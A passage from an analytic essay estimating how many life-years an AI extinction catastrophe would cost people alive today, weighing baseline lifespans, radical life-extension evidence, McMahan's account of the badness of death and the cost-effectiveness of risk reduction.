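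On the wide version of the view, which also counts people who will be born in any case, the total needn't shrink like this. It depends on how many people are alive when the catastrophe happens and how many years they have left. Lewis expected ageing populations to make the loss per person somewhat smaller. However, Sanderson and Scherbov (2005) showed in *Average Remaining Lifetimes Can Increase as Human Populations Age* that the direction of the change depends on whether lives are lengthening faster than the population is ageing.

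Sanderson and Scherbov looked at the remaining life expectancy of a person of median age in Germany, Japan and the United States. In Germany the median age rose from 34.5 in 1960 to 39.9 in 2000, yet the years left at that age rose slightly, from 38.9 to 39.2. For later years, they ran 1,000 simulations for each country, in which life expectancy rose by about two years per decade. Ageing outpaced the gains in life expectancy most clearly in Japan, where they expected the median age to climb from 41.3 in 2000 to 55.0 in 2040 and the years left at that age to fall from 41.1 to 35.0. In Germany they expected the years left to dip to about 36 in the 2020s and then recover to 43.5 by 2090, when the median age would be over 52.

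Those forecasts are uncertain. For Germany in 2090, 95% of simulations fell between 34.4 and 53.5 years. The forecasts also come from period tables for three rich countries, and the world may age differently. But even in Japan, one of the fastest-ageing countries, the fall is only six years over four decades. On the wide view, ageing is therefore a small correction. The steep fall in the table above comes from not counting anyone born after today.

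### What it would cost to save a life-year

Lewis used the total of 247 billion life-years to estimate the cost of saving one life-year by reducing the risk of extinction from any cause, not only AI. He assumed a 1% risk over the century, spread evenly, or 1 in 10,000 each year. He also assumed, borrowing from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that a project costing $1 billion a year would cut the risk over the century by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%.

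With those numbers, a billion dollars spent in one year lowers that year's risk by one in a million, and a millionth of 247 billion life-years is 247,000. Lewis used ranges instead of single values, which raised the average to about 330,000 life-years. The cost per life-year ran from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

If $1 billion saves 330,000 life-years on average, each one costs about $3,000, a third of Lewis's figure. The difference probably arises because Lewis averaged the cost per life-year across possible outcomes, rather than dividing the total cost by the average number of life-years saved. Suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 100,000 or 500,000 life-years. Each life-year costs either $10,000 or $2,000, and the mean of those two costs is $6,000. But the project saves 300,000 life-years on average, at about $3,300 each. Someone who wants to save as many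 expected life-years as possible with a fixed budget should divide by the average number of life-years saved. By that method, Lewis's project looks three times as cost-effective as his headline figure implies.

Two corrections from earlier in this section have opposite effects on the cost. Replacing 247 billion life-years with 372 billion lowers it from $3,000 to about $2,000. But Lewis counted only one year of spending. If the project ran for a century, later spending would protect fewer and fewer of the people alive today, and the average cost would rise to about $7,000 on the narrow view. Lewis made the same point without the figures, and added that the risk is plausibly lower now than it will be later, which would raise the cost further.

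Lewis's other caveats are mostly about the inputs. Changing the shape of the ranges could double or halve the result. He thought his figures for the size of the risk and for how easily money could reduce it were cautious by the standards of effective altruists concerned with the far future. If a sceptic thinks either figure is ten times too high, the cost becomes ten times higher, but this is a disagreement about the facts rather than about whether future people count. The estimate also leaves out any harm from extinction besides lost years of life, such as the loss of things that may be valuable apart from anyone's well-being.

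Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is probably not the best use of money on a person-affecting view, and wrote that "we should be suspicious if it were". At around $10,000 per life-year, it was less cost-effective than the best global health programmes but more cost-effective than the healthcare that rich countries buy at the margin. Lewis was challenging the common belief that extinction risk matters only if future generations do. On his figures, reducing the risk is a reasonable use of money even if future generations don't count, though people who are unsure whether to count them often assume it would then be worthless.

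For AI, the cost per life-year depends heavily on the size of the risk, which doesn't come from life tables. If the risk were 5% over the century instead of 1%, each life-year saved would cost about $400 instead of $2,000, assuming $1 billion a year still removed a hundredth of the risk. Lewis adapted that spending assumption from biosecurity research, and it may be far too optimistic or too pessimistic for AI.

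## What lifespan people would have had without the catastrophe

The cost of saving a life-year from AI depends on how long the people saved would go on to live. In the last section, we estimated this from 2026 death rates, but medicine may lower those rates, with or without AI, and wars or pandemics may raise them. The baseline lifespan is the average number of further years people would have lived without the catastrophe. We count from the date of the catastrophe because people live the years before it either way. Victims live no years after that date, so the baseline lifespan is also the average loss per victim.

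Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "if the catastrophe had not happened", which could describe either a world with safe AI or a world where nobody built advanced AI.

### The possible baselines

The easiest baseline to check is the current life table, which gives the world's population an average of 44.8 more years per person. It leaves out all future medical progress, so a forecast should be higher. For illustration, adding five years per person would bring the average to about 50.

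For a world in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, we could use the life table or the forecast as the baseline, adjusted for the risk of other catastrophes. Bostrom uses his rounded figure of 40 years, but he also insists that the choice is not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", because other new technologies could kill everyone too. Based on the tables in the last section, a 10% risk of such a disaster, spread evenly over the next hundred years, would take roughly 1.3 years off the average.

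Medicine could change this baseline far more. Bostrom imagines a case in which we become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without advanced AI. Expected lifespans would rise as soon as we had good reason to believe this, before anyone received the treatment. People would face five years of risk at the present rate and then 45 years at about a tenth of it, so their risk of dying over the next 50 years would be about what they now face in nine and a half. They would therefore lose more years of life in an AI catastrophe, even if AI played no part in the medical advance.

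If safe AI arrives and ends ageing, the baseline is the extended lifespan of 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which safe AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself is hard to treat, and the baseline is then 60 years.

Someone who is unsure which of these worlds to expect can average the lifespans, weighting each by its probability. A 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 40 give a mixed baseline of 176 years. Because this is an average, hardly anyone in the example would live for 176 years.

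### The ideal lifespan in health statistics

Health statisticians often count lost years against a standard life expectancy rather than a prediction of how long each person would have lived. The Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) coordinates, multiplies the deaths from each cause by the standard life expectancy at the age of death. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* bases this standard on the lowest death rate recorded at each age in any place with more than five million people, so the rates for infants and for 70-year-olds may come from different countries. This gives a life expectancy at birth of about 89 years, which is longer than the average in any country. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), from the study's 2023 round, again uses the lowest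 death rates found in any country.

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes separate estimates, most recently in *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), that add the years people lose by dying early to the years of healthy life they lose to disability. Their standard life expectancy is higher still, at about 92 years from birth, because they use the figure forecasters projected for the longest-lived countries in 2050.

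The main reason for using such a standard is fairness. With local life tables, an African baby's death would count for much less than a Japanese baby's, because the dangers of living in a poor country would reduce the years counted as lost. With a common standard, deaths at the same age count equally wherever they happen. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* reports that the average age at death in 2023 was 80.9 for women in rich countries and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa, a gap that an estimate of lost years ought to show.

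Subtracting the average age of 34.3 from the 89-year standard leaves an average of about 55 years per person alive today. Subtraction works fairly well because hardly anyone dies young under the standard. The world's population would then lose about 455 billion life-years in a catastrophe, instead of 372 billion.

As a prediction of lifespan, however, IHME's standard is too high for people saved by ordinary medicine. A child in a poor country who is saved from measles by a vaccine still faces that country's other dangers, and probably won't live to 89. The same standard is far too low for a world where AI has ended ageing. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years also comes from a death rate observed in real people, but he applies the rate for young adults to every age, which assumes that ageing has stopped, while IHME uses the best rate at each age.

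### Choosing a baseline for safety work

Suppose some safety research makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't change the date when advanced AI arrives. The people it saves will go on to live in a world that has safe AI, so we should count the years they would have in that world:

gain per person = fall in risk × baseline lifespan

The table shows what it is worth to cut the risk from 10% to 9%, if the catastrophe would happen now.

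| Baseline | Years per person | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI, using Bostrom's rounded figure | 40 | 0.4 years |
| Life table for 2026 | 44.8 | 0.45 years |
| Life table plus five years of medical progress | about 50 | 0.5 years |
| Ideal standard, using IHME's table | about 55 | 0.55 years |
| Safe AI that adds 20 years | 60 | 0.6 years |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 176 | 1.76 years |
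| Safe AI that ends ageing for everyone | 1,400 | 14 years |

The first five baselines give similar results, between about five and seven months per person, so the choice among them matters little to someone who doubts that anyone alive today will live for centuries. The large differences come from the chance of radical life extension. A ban on advanced AI could prevent the same catastrophe, but its supporters couldn't count the 14 years as a benefit, because the ban would also prevent the safe AI expected to provide them.

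Safe AI may fail to end ageing, or end it too late for many people, so a mixed baseline makes more sense for safety research than always using 1,400 years. The probability in the mix must be the chance of radical life extension if the catastrophe does not happen. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and the overall chance that people alive today will receive radical life extension at 10%. Nobody receives it after a catastrophe, so the chance is 20% in the half of cases where people survive. This gives a baseline of 312 years, whereas the overall chance would give 176. People who are pessimistic about AI can easily undervalue safety research by using the overall chance.

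They can also overvalue the research, which matters only in cases where AI would otherwise have killed everyone. If the AI in those cases is only just under control, people may not dare to use it for ambitious medical research, and radical life extension may be less likely than in the average world with safe AI. If the chance of radical life extension in those cases were 5%, the baseline would fall to 108 years.

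The date of the catastrophe matters proportionally less with extended lifespans than with ordinary ones. If the danger comes in ten years instead of now, the value of cutting the risk by one percentage point falls from 0.45 years to 0.35 at 2026 death rates. With extended lifespans, it falls only from 14 years to 12.8, because people who are ten years older when ageing ends can still expect another 1,400 years.

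### McMahan's problem of comparison

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that even the loss from a single death can depend on the decision someone is making. Like deprivationists, he judges how bad a death is by the life the person would otherwise have had, which need not be an immortal one. When a friend dies at 40, we are usually sorry that she died then, rather than that she was mortal. McMahan therefore compares a death with what would have happened without that particular death.

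There are many ways a death might not have happened. In one of McMahan's examples, a 20-year-old man has leukaemia and dies of a haemorrhage. If only the haemorrhage had been prevented, he would have lived for a few more days, in pain and barely conscious, but if he had never had leukaemia, he would have had a long and prosperous life. McMahan thinks his family could reasonably see his death as both a release and a tragedy. A doctor deciding whether to prevent the haemorrhage should compare death with those few bad days, but a doctor deciding whether to use a new treatment that could bring several years of remission should count those years.

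The philosopher John Broome holds that once we know what a death is better than and worse than, there is nothing more to find out about how bad it is. McMahan is reluctant to go that far, because one comparison usually seems enough. When an absent-minded man steps in front of a bus and dies, we compare his death with what would have happened if he had looked first and stayed on the kerb, even though the bus could also have hit him less hard and left him with brain damage.

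McMahan thinks we usually imagine the best future that was open to the victim, removing the cause of death as completely as possible. We also keep the victim's earlier life unchanged and ignore outlandish possibilities, such as rescue by aliens. He is describing how people think and doesn't claim that reason requires them to think this way.

An estimate of expected loss should weight each possible lifespan by its probability. If the chance of radical life extension is 10%, people lose 1,400 years in the best case but 176 on average. The habit of imagining the best possible future would be a poor guide to spending on AI safety, because we would count 1,400 years per person even if the chance of getting them was tiny. McMahan himself says we should discount our estimates of what a victim lost because we can't be sure how the victim's life would have gone, and weighting by probability does this.

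### People who would soon have died anyway

McMahan's comparison seems to understate the loss when a victim would soon have died of something else. In another of his examples, a bus kills a healthy-looking man of 20, and the autopsy finds a weak blood vessel in his brain that would have burst and killed him within a week. If we imagine only that the bus missed him, he lost at most a week of life. Yet the autopsy finding doesn't seem to make his death any less bad.

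We could also remove the later causes of death, such as first a burst blood vessel and then a heart attack that would have killed the person at 60, but we would have to stop somewhere. If we stop at a normal lifespan, we would have to say that an energetic person who has already passed it loses nothing by being killed by a bus. Life tables avoid this problem because they give even a 95-year-old some expected years of life.

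Capping the lifespan at the longest possible human life doesn't work either. The record when McMahan wrote was 122 years. He imagines a scientist who discovers how to extend the maximum but is killed by lightning before telling anyone. If losing that discovery would be a misfortune for the rest of us, we can lose years beyond any age that people have reached. And if we keep removing causes of death without limit but let ageing continue, we compare the young man's death with endless decrepitude, so every death looks like a blessing.

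McMahan's solution is to distinguish what the man lost because of the accident from what he lost overall. The accident alone deprived him of a week of life. Overall, he lost at least 40 years because of the accident and the weak blood vessel together. His mother has no reason to feel better, since the autopsy changed the explanation of his loss but not its size.

For most people alive today, ageing is like the weak blood vessel, except that it will take decades to kill them. If nobody would have found a way to stop ageing, they lose their ordinary remaining years in an AI catastrophe. They also miss out on the centuries they might have had without ageing, but preventing the catastrophe would not have given them those. If safe AI would have ended ageing, they lose the whole 1,400 years because of the catastrophe. Anyone who counts the extra centuries as a loss from the catastrophe therefore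 has to argue that people would probably have lived them, not just that people would be better off without ageing.

A second AI could also kill the people who were saved from the first. McMahan discusses a cavalry officer who is shot dead by one Russian soldier, but would have been shot by another seconds later. We naturally treat the two soldiers as a single danger and imagine the officer riding elsewhere on the battlefield. That may be a sensible way to think about his death, but it could mislead someone who can stop only one of the soldiers. Suppose safety researchers prevent a catastrophe at one company, and there is a 50% chance that another company's AI would kill everyone a year later. With a 40-year baseline, the researchers have gained each person an average of 20.5 years. With a 1,400-year baseline, the gain is about 700 years. An agreement that made both companies' systems safe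 would gain each person the full 40 or 1,400 years.

A short baseline would not excuse whoever caused the first catastrophe. As McMahan points out, most people think it is wrong to kill someone maliciously even if the victim would have died of a haemorrhage within minutes. The number of lost years measures the harm to the victim, but killing can also be wrong for other reasons.

### A cure that might have come in time

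Some readers may still object that nobody can lose years that depend on a treatment nobody has invented, but a case from McMahan suggests otherwise. A patient dies at 20 of a genetic disease that has killed everyone who ever had it by that age, and there is no prospect of a cure. The death still seems as bad as that of a 20-year-old killed by a bus. McMahan thinks this is because we imagine a cure. Researchers have found cures for diseases that seemed hopeless before, so it makes sense to regret that they didn't find this one in time, and much less sense to regret that aliens didn't bring one.

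That explains why people grieve over the missing years, but it doesn't settle how many of them to count in a decision. Suppose, for example, that tuberculosis killed a 30-year-old man in 1945. Streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against the disease, came into wide use in the late 1940s, so his family could reasonably mourn the decades it might have given him. But better nursing that kept him alive for one more month would have gained him only that month, while nursing that kept him alive until 1950 might have gained him 40 years.

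Now suppose that a car killed two other men with tuberculosis in 1945. Untreated, one would have died of the disease in 1946 and the other in 1950. The first man lost about a year of life, because the drug would have come too late for him. The second would probably have received it. A doctor in 1945 who relied on the survival figures of the time would have said that the second man lost five years, and would have been wrong by decades. The comparison can therefore include a cure that doesn't exist yet, provided that it would have reached the victim in time.

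The drug's later arrival did not harm the man, who was already dead, even though it means that the accident took more from him. McMahan answers a similar puzzle about improvements that come after someone's death by arguing that withholding the improvement would not reduce the dead person's overall loss. The death would just no longer be the only cause of that loss.

In 1945 nobody could have been sure that a cure would arrive by 1950. If the doctor had put the chance at 20%, the second man's expected loss would have been 12 years, from a 20% chance of losing 40 and an 80% chance of losing five. That would have been the right number for deciding how much to spend on preventing the accident, even though he turned out to have lost about 40. The mixed baseline of 176 years likewise weights a future cure for ageing by its probability.

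However, the doctor had much better evidence. Penicillin was already curing other infections in 1945, whereas nobody has yet stopped a person from ageing. Small disagreements about the chance of stopping ageing change the baseline a lot, because each percentage point adds 13.6 years.

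## How long an extended life could be, and who alive today might get one

The mixed baseline of 176 years combines two guesses: that people who no longer aged would live another 1,400 years on average, and that people alive today have a 10% chance of reaching a point where they no longer age. Death statistics give some support to the 1,400 years. The 10% is harder to check, because medicine has so far lengthened lives without slowing ageing.

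### Life expectancy without ageing

Adults become likelier to die with each year of age, mainly because their bodies deteriorate. Without ageing, the mortality rate could stay the same for life. Restaurant glasses are a bit like this, since an old one is about as likely to be dropped tomorrow as a new one. If m is the yearly chance of dying, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. Adding up these chances for all future years gives the life expectancy:

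(1 − m) + (1 − m)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − m)<sup>3</sup> + … = (1 − m) ÷ m ≈ 1 ÷ m

Bostrom takes his death rate of 0.07% a year from a range of 0.05% to 0.08%, which corresponds to life expectancies of 2,000 to 1,250 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen use 0.13%, the share of Americans aged 30 and 31 who died in 2019, and get about 770 years. Life expectancy without ageing therefore nearly halves if we use the death rate of average Americans of about 30 instead of that of healthy people in their early twenties.

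| Yearly chance of dying | Life expectancy | Chance of living 100 more years | 1,000 more years | 10,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 1,400 years | 93% | 50% | 0.09% |
| 0.13% | 770 years | 88% | 27% | 0.0002% |

Even at the lower rate, half of people would die within about 990 years, and the average is higher only because a few would live several thousand. Someone who had already lived 1,000 years could still expect another 1,400.

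Bostrom's figure also requires medicine to reverse ageing, not just stop it. If a drug stopped 80-year-olds from ageing but repaired nothing, their yearly risk of dying would stay at 5.9%, and they could expect 17 more years instead of eight and a half. To give them 1,400 more years, doctors would have to cut that risk by a factor of 84.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young adults. Halving the mortality rate doubles life expectancy, so an average over several possible rates depends heavily on the lowest one. At a yearly risk of death of one in a million, people would live a million years on average, and a 1% chance of such a world would add 10,000 years to anyone's expected lifespan. Possibilities like this soon outweigh everything else in a calculation that includes them,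 and using a fixed figure of 1,400 years leaves them out.

### Adding the risk of extinction

Both mortality rates come from years without a world war or a global catastrophe, as Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge for theirs. People who live for centuries would be exposed to such dangers for much longer than we are. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction x, we can add it to the mortality rate:

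life expectancy ≈ 1 ÷ (m + x)

| Yearly risk of extinction | Risk over a century | Life expectancy if m is 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,400 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1,250 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 590 years |
| 0.18% | 17% | 400 years |
| 1% | 63% | 93 years |

The 0.18% row corresponds to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, cited by Gustafsson and Kosonen, that humanity has a one in six chance of going extinct in the next hundred years. Ord's figure includes the danger from AI, but a baseline describes a world that has avoided the AI catastrophe, so using the full one in six would count part of that danger twice.

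A yearly risk of 0.1% shortens an ordinary lifespan by only about 1.3 years, but an extended one by more than 800. To expect a lifespan of 1,400 years, we have to assume that civilisation will become far safer than many researchers think it is now, and stay that way for many centuries. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would make it safer by helping to prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

A temporary extinction risk shortens extended lives much less than a permanent one. If the risk were 1% a year for 20 years and then disappeared, people who had stopped ageing would still live for about 1,150 years on average. With a permanent risk of 0.1% a year, the average would be 590 years.

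### Combining the length with the chance

Written as a formula, the mixed baseline is:

expected lifespan = chance of extension × extended lifespan + (1 − chance of extension) × ordinary lifespan

The table gives results for an ordinary lifespan of 40 years and four of the extended lifespans above. The last row gives the chance at which the extended part of the sum equals the ordinary part.

| Chance of extension | 1,400 years | 770 years | 590 years | 93 years |
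|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 47 | 46 | 41 |
| 10% | 176 | 113 | 95 | 45 |
| 50% | 720 | 405 | 315 | 67 |
| Both parts equal at | 2.8% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 30% |

If an extended life lasts 1,400 years and a person has more than about a 2.8% chance of getting one, most of the years they can expect to lose in a catastrophe are years that only radical life extension could provide. Bostrom said in 2003 that the chance should not be put below about 1%, but at 1% the ordinary 40 years still make up nearly three quarters of the total.

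Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate a higher threshold, 8%, because they ask whether a person can expect more life after the next hundred years than during them. They use the 770-year lifespan, assume that a 30-year-old American has 50 ordinary years left, and count about 94 years of any extended life as falling within the next hundred. With Bostrom's mortality rate, their threshold would fall to about 4%. A 10% chance is above the threshold in both calculations, and a 1% chance is below it.

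### Past gains in life expectancy

Demographers have good evidence that existing medicine will not soon make lives radically longer. S. Jay Olshansky predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow. In 2024, he and his colleagues checked that prediction against death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that the gains slowed almost everywhere. Even in Hong Kong, which has the world's longest-lived population, the team expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

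Olshansky's team concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century, but they were not referring to an end to ageing. They meant that life expectancy would keep rising by about three years per decade, as it did in rich countries for most of the 20th century. If it had kept rising at that rate, 6% of Japanese women would live to 150, which the team hoped readers would find ridiculous. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), average life expectancy rose during the study period while the maximum lifespan did not change. We would expect this if medicine had kept more people alive into old age without slowing ageing.

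Forecasts for particular birth years support this. José Andrade and two colleagues used six methods to predict how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. People born in the first decades of the 20th century lived, on average, about five and a half months longer than those born the year before. For the later birth years, the forecast gain is two and a half to three and a half months, and no birth year reaches an average of 100, according to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025). Most of the earlier gains came from preventing deaths among infants and small children, which are now rare in these countries.

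The slowdown may not mean that people have reached a biological limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe. By 2018–2019, the average gain in life expectancy had fallen to 55 days a year for men and 35 for women, about half the 1990s figure. But in the regions with the highest life expectancy, the gain held steady at roughly two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. People in the healthiest regions already avoid many of those deaths.

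If everyone kept up with those leading regions for the next 50 years, men would gain about ten years of life expectancy and women about six. Olshansky's team and more optimistic demographers therefore differ by a few years, and whoever is right, the baseline stays far below 100 more years per person.

None of this work rules out a treatment for ageing. Olshansky's team explicitly excepted technologies that address ageing itself, and Andrade's forecasts could not include treatments that did not exist when the death rates were recorded. Together, these studies are strong evidence that people have only a tiny chance of living for centuries if medicine continues as before, but weak evidence about a world with safe superintelligence, which is the world that matters for valuing safety research.

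### Predictions from AI companies

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much longer lives. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of its arrival. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory experiments. He expected this progress to include a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years. As support, he pointed to drugs that already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

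A lifespan of 150 would give the average person alive today, who is 34, about 115 more years. That is nearly three times the ordinary 40, but only about a twelfth of the 1,400-year figure. A 10% chance of living to 150 would raise the mixed baseline from 40 years to just under 48, compared with 176 for a 10% chance of 1,400 more years. Amodei's doubling of the human lifespan is therefore not enough to support the 1,400-year figure.

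If AI compresses a century of research into a decade, people also gain only what that century would have produced, which on the trends in the leading European regions would be 12 to 20 extra years of life expectancy. Amodei and Olshansky could agree about how much AI will speed up research and still disagree about lifespans, because Amodei assumes that biologists would have learned to slow ageing by 2100 and Olshansky sees no evidence that they would.

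Some of the missing years could come from what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls escape velocity. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he argued that the first treatments for ageing need not be very good. If they give people an extra 20 years, researchers have 20 years to develop better ones, which might give the same people another 20, and so on. Amodei also thought a lifespan of 150 might give people enough time for this, though he said there was no guarantee that it was biologically possible.

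The argument depends on a long run of successes. Suppose the first treatment gives a person 20 extra years, and there is always an 80% chance that the next one arrives in time and gives 20 more. The person can then expect 100 extra years in total (20 ÷ 0.2). To reach an average of 1,400 extra years, the chance of success would have to be 98.6% each time. The chance might rise as researchers learned more, but expecting the first treatment to work is not enough reason to assume that the rest will arrive in time.

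In November 2026, Amodei told potential investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. The same month, OpenAI president Greg Brockman predicted major medical advances within 18 months and said that AI could eventually make death a choice (TechSpot, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026). Both men have a financial interest in such forecasts. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), some medical experts replied that AI could help a great deal, but that the necessary trials rule out complete cures within ten years. The article added that AI had not yet cured any disease.

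Even if Amodei is right about these diseases, curing them would not end ageing. Olshansky compares treating old people's diseases to Whac-A-Mole, because the longer people live, the more diseases they get and the faster they get them. A 90-year-old without cancer or heart disease still has a 90-year-old's immune system and bones. Only a treatment for ageing itself could lower that person's risk of dying to 0.07% a year.

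### Reprogramming old cells

Biologists can already slow or partly reverse some effects of ageing in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, a 2025 essay in favour of longer lives, describes three methods. Silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. Researchers have also extended animals' lives by clearing out senescent cells, which no longer work properly and inflame the tissue around them. Reprogramming old cells to behave like young ones has lengthened the remaining lives of aged animals.

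Reprogramming reached human patients in 2026. Shinya Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for showing that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A cell that went all the way back would no longer do its job in the body, so Life Biosciences, a biotechnology company co-founded by David Sinclair, switches on only three of the genes, and only for a limited time. In 2020, Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard found that this regenerated damaged optic nerves in mice and restored some of their sight. Life Biosciences (2026) announced on 9 June that it had treated the first person in a trial of its therapy, ER-100.

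ER-100 is for glaucoma and another disease of the optic nerve. A doctor injects one eye with a harmless virus that carries the three genes into the eye's cells, and the patient then takes an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on. In October, the company reported on its first three patients. The treatment appeared safe, and two patients had early signs of better vision, according to Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (2026) adds that the three received the lowest dose, that the improvement appeared in tests on day 56, and that nobody knows yet how long it will last. The company plans to treat at most 18 people in this trial.

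These results make it more likely that reprogramming can treat some diseases of old age. They provide little evidence about lifespans, because they concern three people's eyes rather than the whole body. In *World-first* (Ledford, 2026), the neurobiologist Pete Williams says a bigger question is whether the treated cells are really younger and whether the method could lengthen lives. The company's chief scientific officer, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, is also cautious about rejuvenating the whole body: "We hope to get there someday, but we're not there now."

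Cancer is the main worry, since a cell reprogrammed too far may start to grow without control. Testing this in an eye is fairly safe, but reprogramming every organ would put them all at risk at once. In *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), a team that includes the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks doubts that any of the leading proposals will let people live as long as they like, partly because the body's systems are so closely connected that doctors could hardly stop ageing without serious side effects. Far more capable AI might find a way round this, but people who expect it to are relying on the AI rather than on any trial results so far.

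### From a treatment to a longer life

The chance in the mixed formula is the chance that a person actually receives radical life extension, which is lower than the chance that someone invents it:

chance of extension = chance that a treatment is possible and someone finds it × chance of living until it is available × chance that it works at the person's age × chance of getting access to it

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. If they were 50%, 80%, 50% and 50%, the product would be 10%. Someone who thinks the first factor is 50% can therefore still get the mixed baseline of 176 years, whereas using 50% for the whole chain would give 720 years. The factors may also rise and fall together. An AI good enough to reverse ageing could probably also help to test and manufacture the treatment, so someone who is optimistic about the discovery has some reason to be optimistic about the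 rest.

Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence would not reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. But his basic model lowers the mortality rate as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched. Trials and distribution could still take some time after a launch, even if superintelligence sped them up.

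How long a trial of an anti-ageing treatment takes depends on the participants' ages. If a treatment gave 80-year-olds the death rate of healthy young adults, a trial would show this quickly, because about 170 of every 1,000 untreated people would die within three years, compared with about two of every 1,000 treated people. A treatment that prevents ageing in 30-year-olds would take decades to test this way, because hardly anyone in either group would die. Cancers and other side effects could also take years to appear. No trial could confirm that people will live for 1,400 years, so the first patients would have to decide whether to take the treatment without that evidence.

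Anti-ageing treatments may come too late to undo damage that people alive today already have. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention research suggesting that people may need treatment when they are very young, and warn readers that "if you can read this, it may be too late for you". ER-100, for example, is meant to revive nerve cells that have stopped working properly, but in glaucoma many have already died, and the body can't easily replace them. Amodei also thought Alzheimer's would be easier to prevent than to reverse.

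Suppose a treatment available today worked only for children under 15, who make up 24% of the world's population. If all of them received it and everyone else lived an ordinary life, the average remaining life for people alive now would be about 365 years. This is about a quarter of 1,400, but eight times the ordinary average of 44.8. The estimate could therefore remain large even if most of today's adults are too old to benefit, although almost all of the extra years would then belong to children.

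People also have to stay alive until the treatment arrives. The table below assumes that death rates stay at their 2026 levels until then, and that the treatment is certain to arrive, works at any age, and immediately reaches everyone still alive.

| Treatment arrives | Share of people alive today who live to receive it | Average further years for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 1,400 |
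| In 10 years | 92% | 1,290 |
| In 20 years | 82% | 1,170 |
| In 50 years | 43% | 640 |

These averages combine age groups with very different prospects. Most people aged 65 and over would die during a 20-year wait, while most children under 15 would live to receive the treatment even if it took 50 years. An 80-year-old today probably needs it by the mid-2030s, which would require Amodei's fastest timetable and very short trials. A 20-year-old could benefit even if the research took until the 2070s.

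Existing health care doesn't reach everyone, and world life expectancy is still about 15 years below IHME's ideal standard of 89. A treatment for ageing might spread faster than existing care has, since governments would save on pensions and on the care of frail old people, and AI might make the treatment cheap to produce. But it might spread slowly if it has to be tailored to each patient or repeated every few years.

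Limited access lowers the average just as scientific doubt does. If the treatment were certain to work but only one person in ten could get it, the average would be 176 years, the same as if everyone had a 10% chance. Judged only by total life-years, the two cases are equally good. But in the first, nine people in ten would grow old and die knowing that others did not have to. If the treatment went to those who could pay, most of the extra years in the estimate would go to the rich.

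## How much a person loses by missing centuries of life

Suppose safe AI really would give everyone 1,400 more years. It still doesn't follow that people would lose 35 times as much by dying now as they would with only 40 years left. Life-years measure time, and the loss depends on how good that time would have been for the person. Deprivationists, who think death is bad because of the good life it takes away, need five premises to reach the figure of 35:

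1. Death harms people if it takes away good life that they would otherwise have had.
2. The harm is as large as that life would have been good for them.
3. A year of an extended life would be as good, on average, as a year of an ordinary one.
4. The value of a life is the sum of the values of its years.
5. Years in the distant future matter as much to a person now as years in the near future.

If each good year of life counts as 1, someone who dies with 40 years left loses 40, and someone who dies with 1,400 years left loses 1,400, which is 35 times as much. Mosakas defends the deprivation account, on which death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had, and concludes that most people have good reason to want radical life extension. That is a much weaker claim than that the second person loses 35 times as much. An extra century is worth having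 if it contains more good than bad, but it counts as 100 only if it is as good as the decades before it and matters as much to the person now.

### Whether death harms the person who dies

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death is bad for the person who dies, writing that "when death is come, we are not". As Mosakas reconstructs the argument, things can be good or bad only for someone capable of awareness, and death ends awareness for ever.

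If Epicurus was right, people lose nothing by dying, whether they had 40 years left or 1,400. An ordinary death still hurts the family and friends who grieve. But if AI killed everyone at once and without pain, nobody would be left to grieve, so an Epicurean who also holds the narrow person-affecting view would have to deny that the catastrophe was bad.

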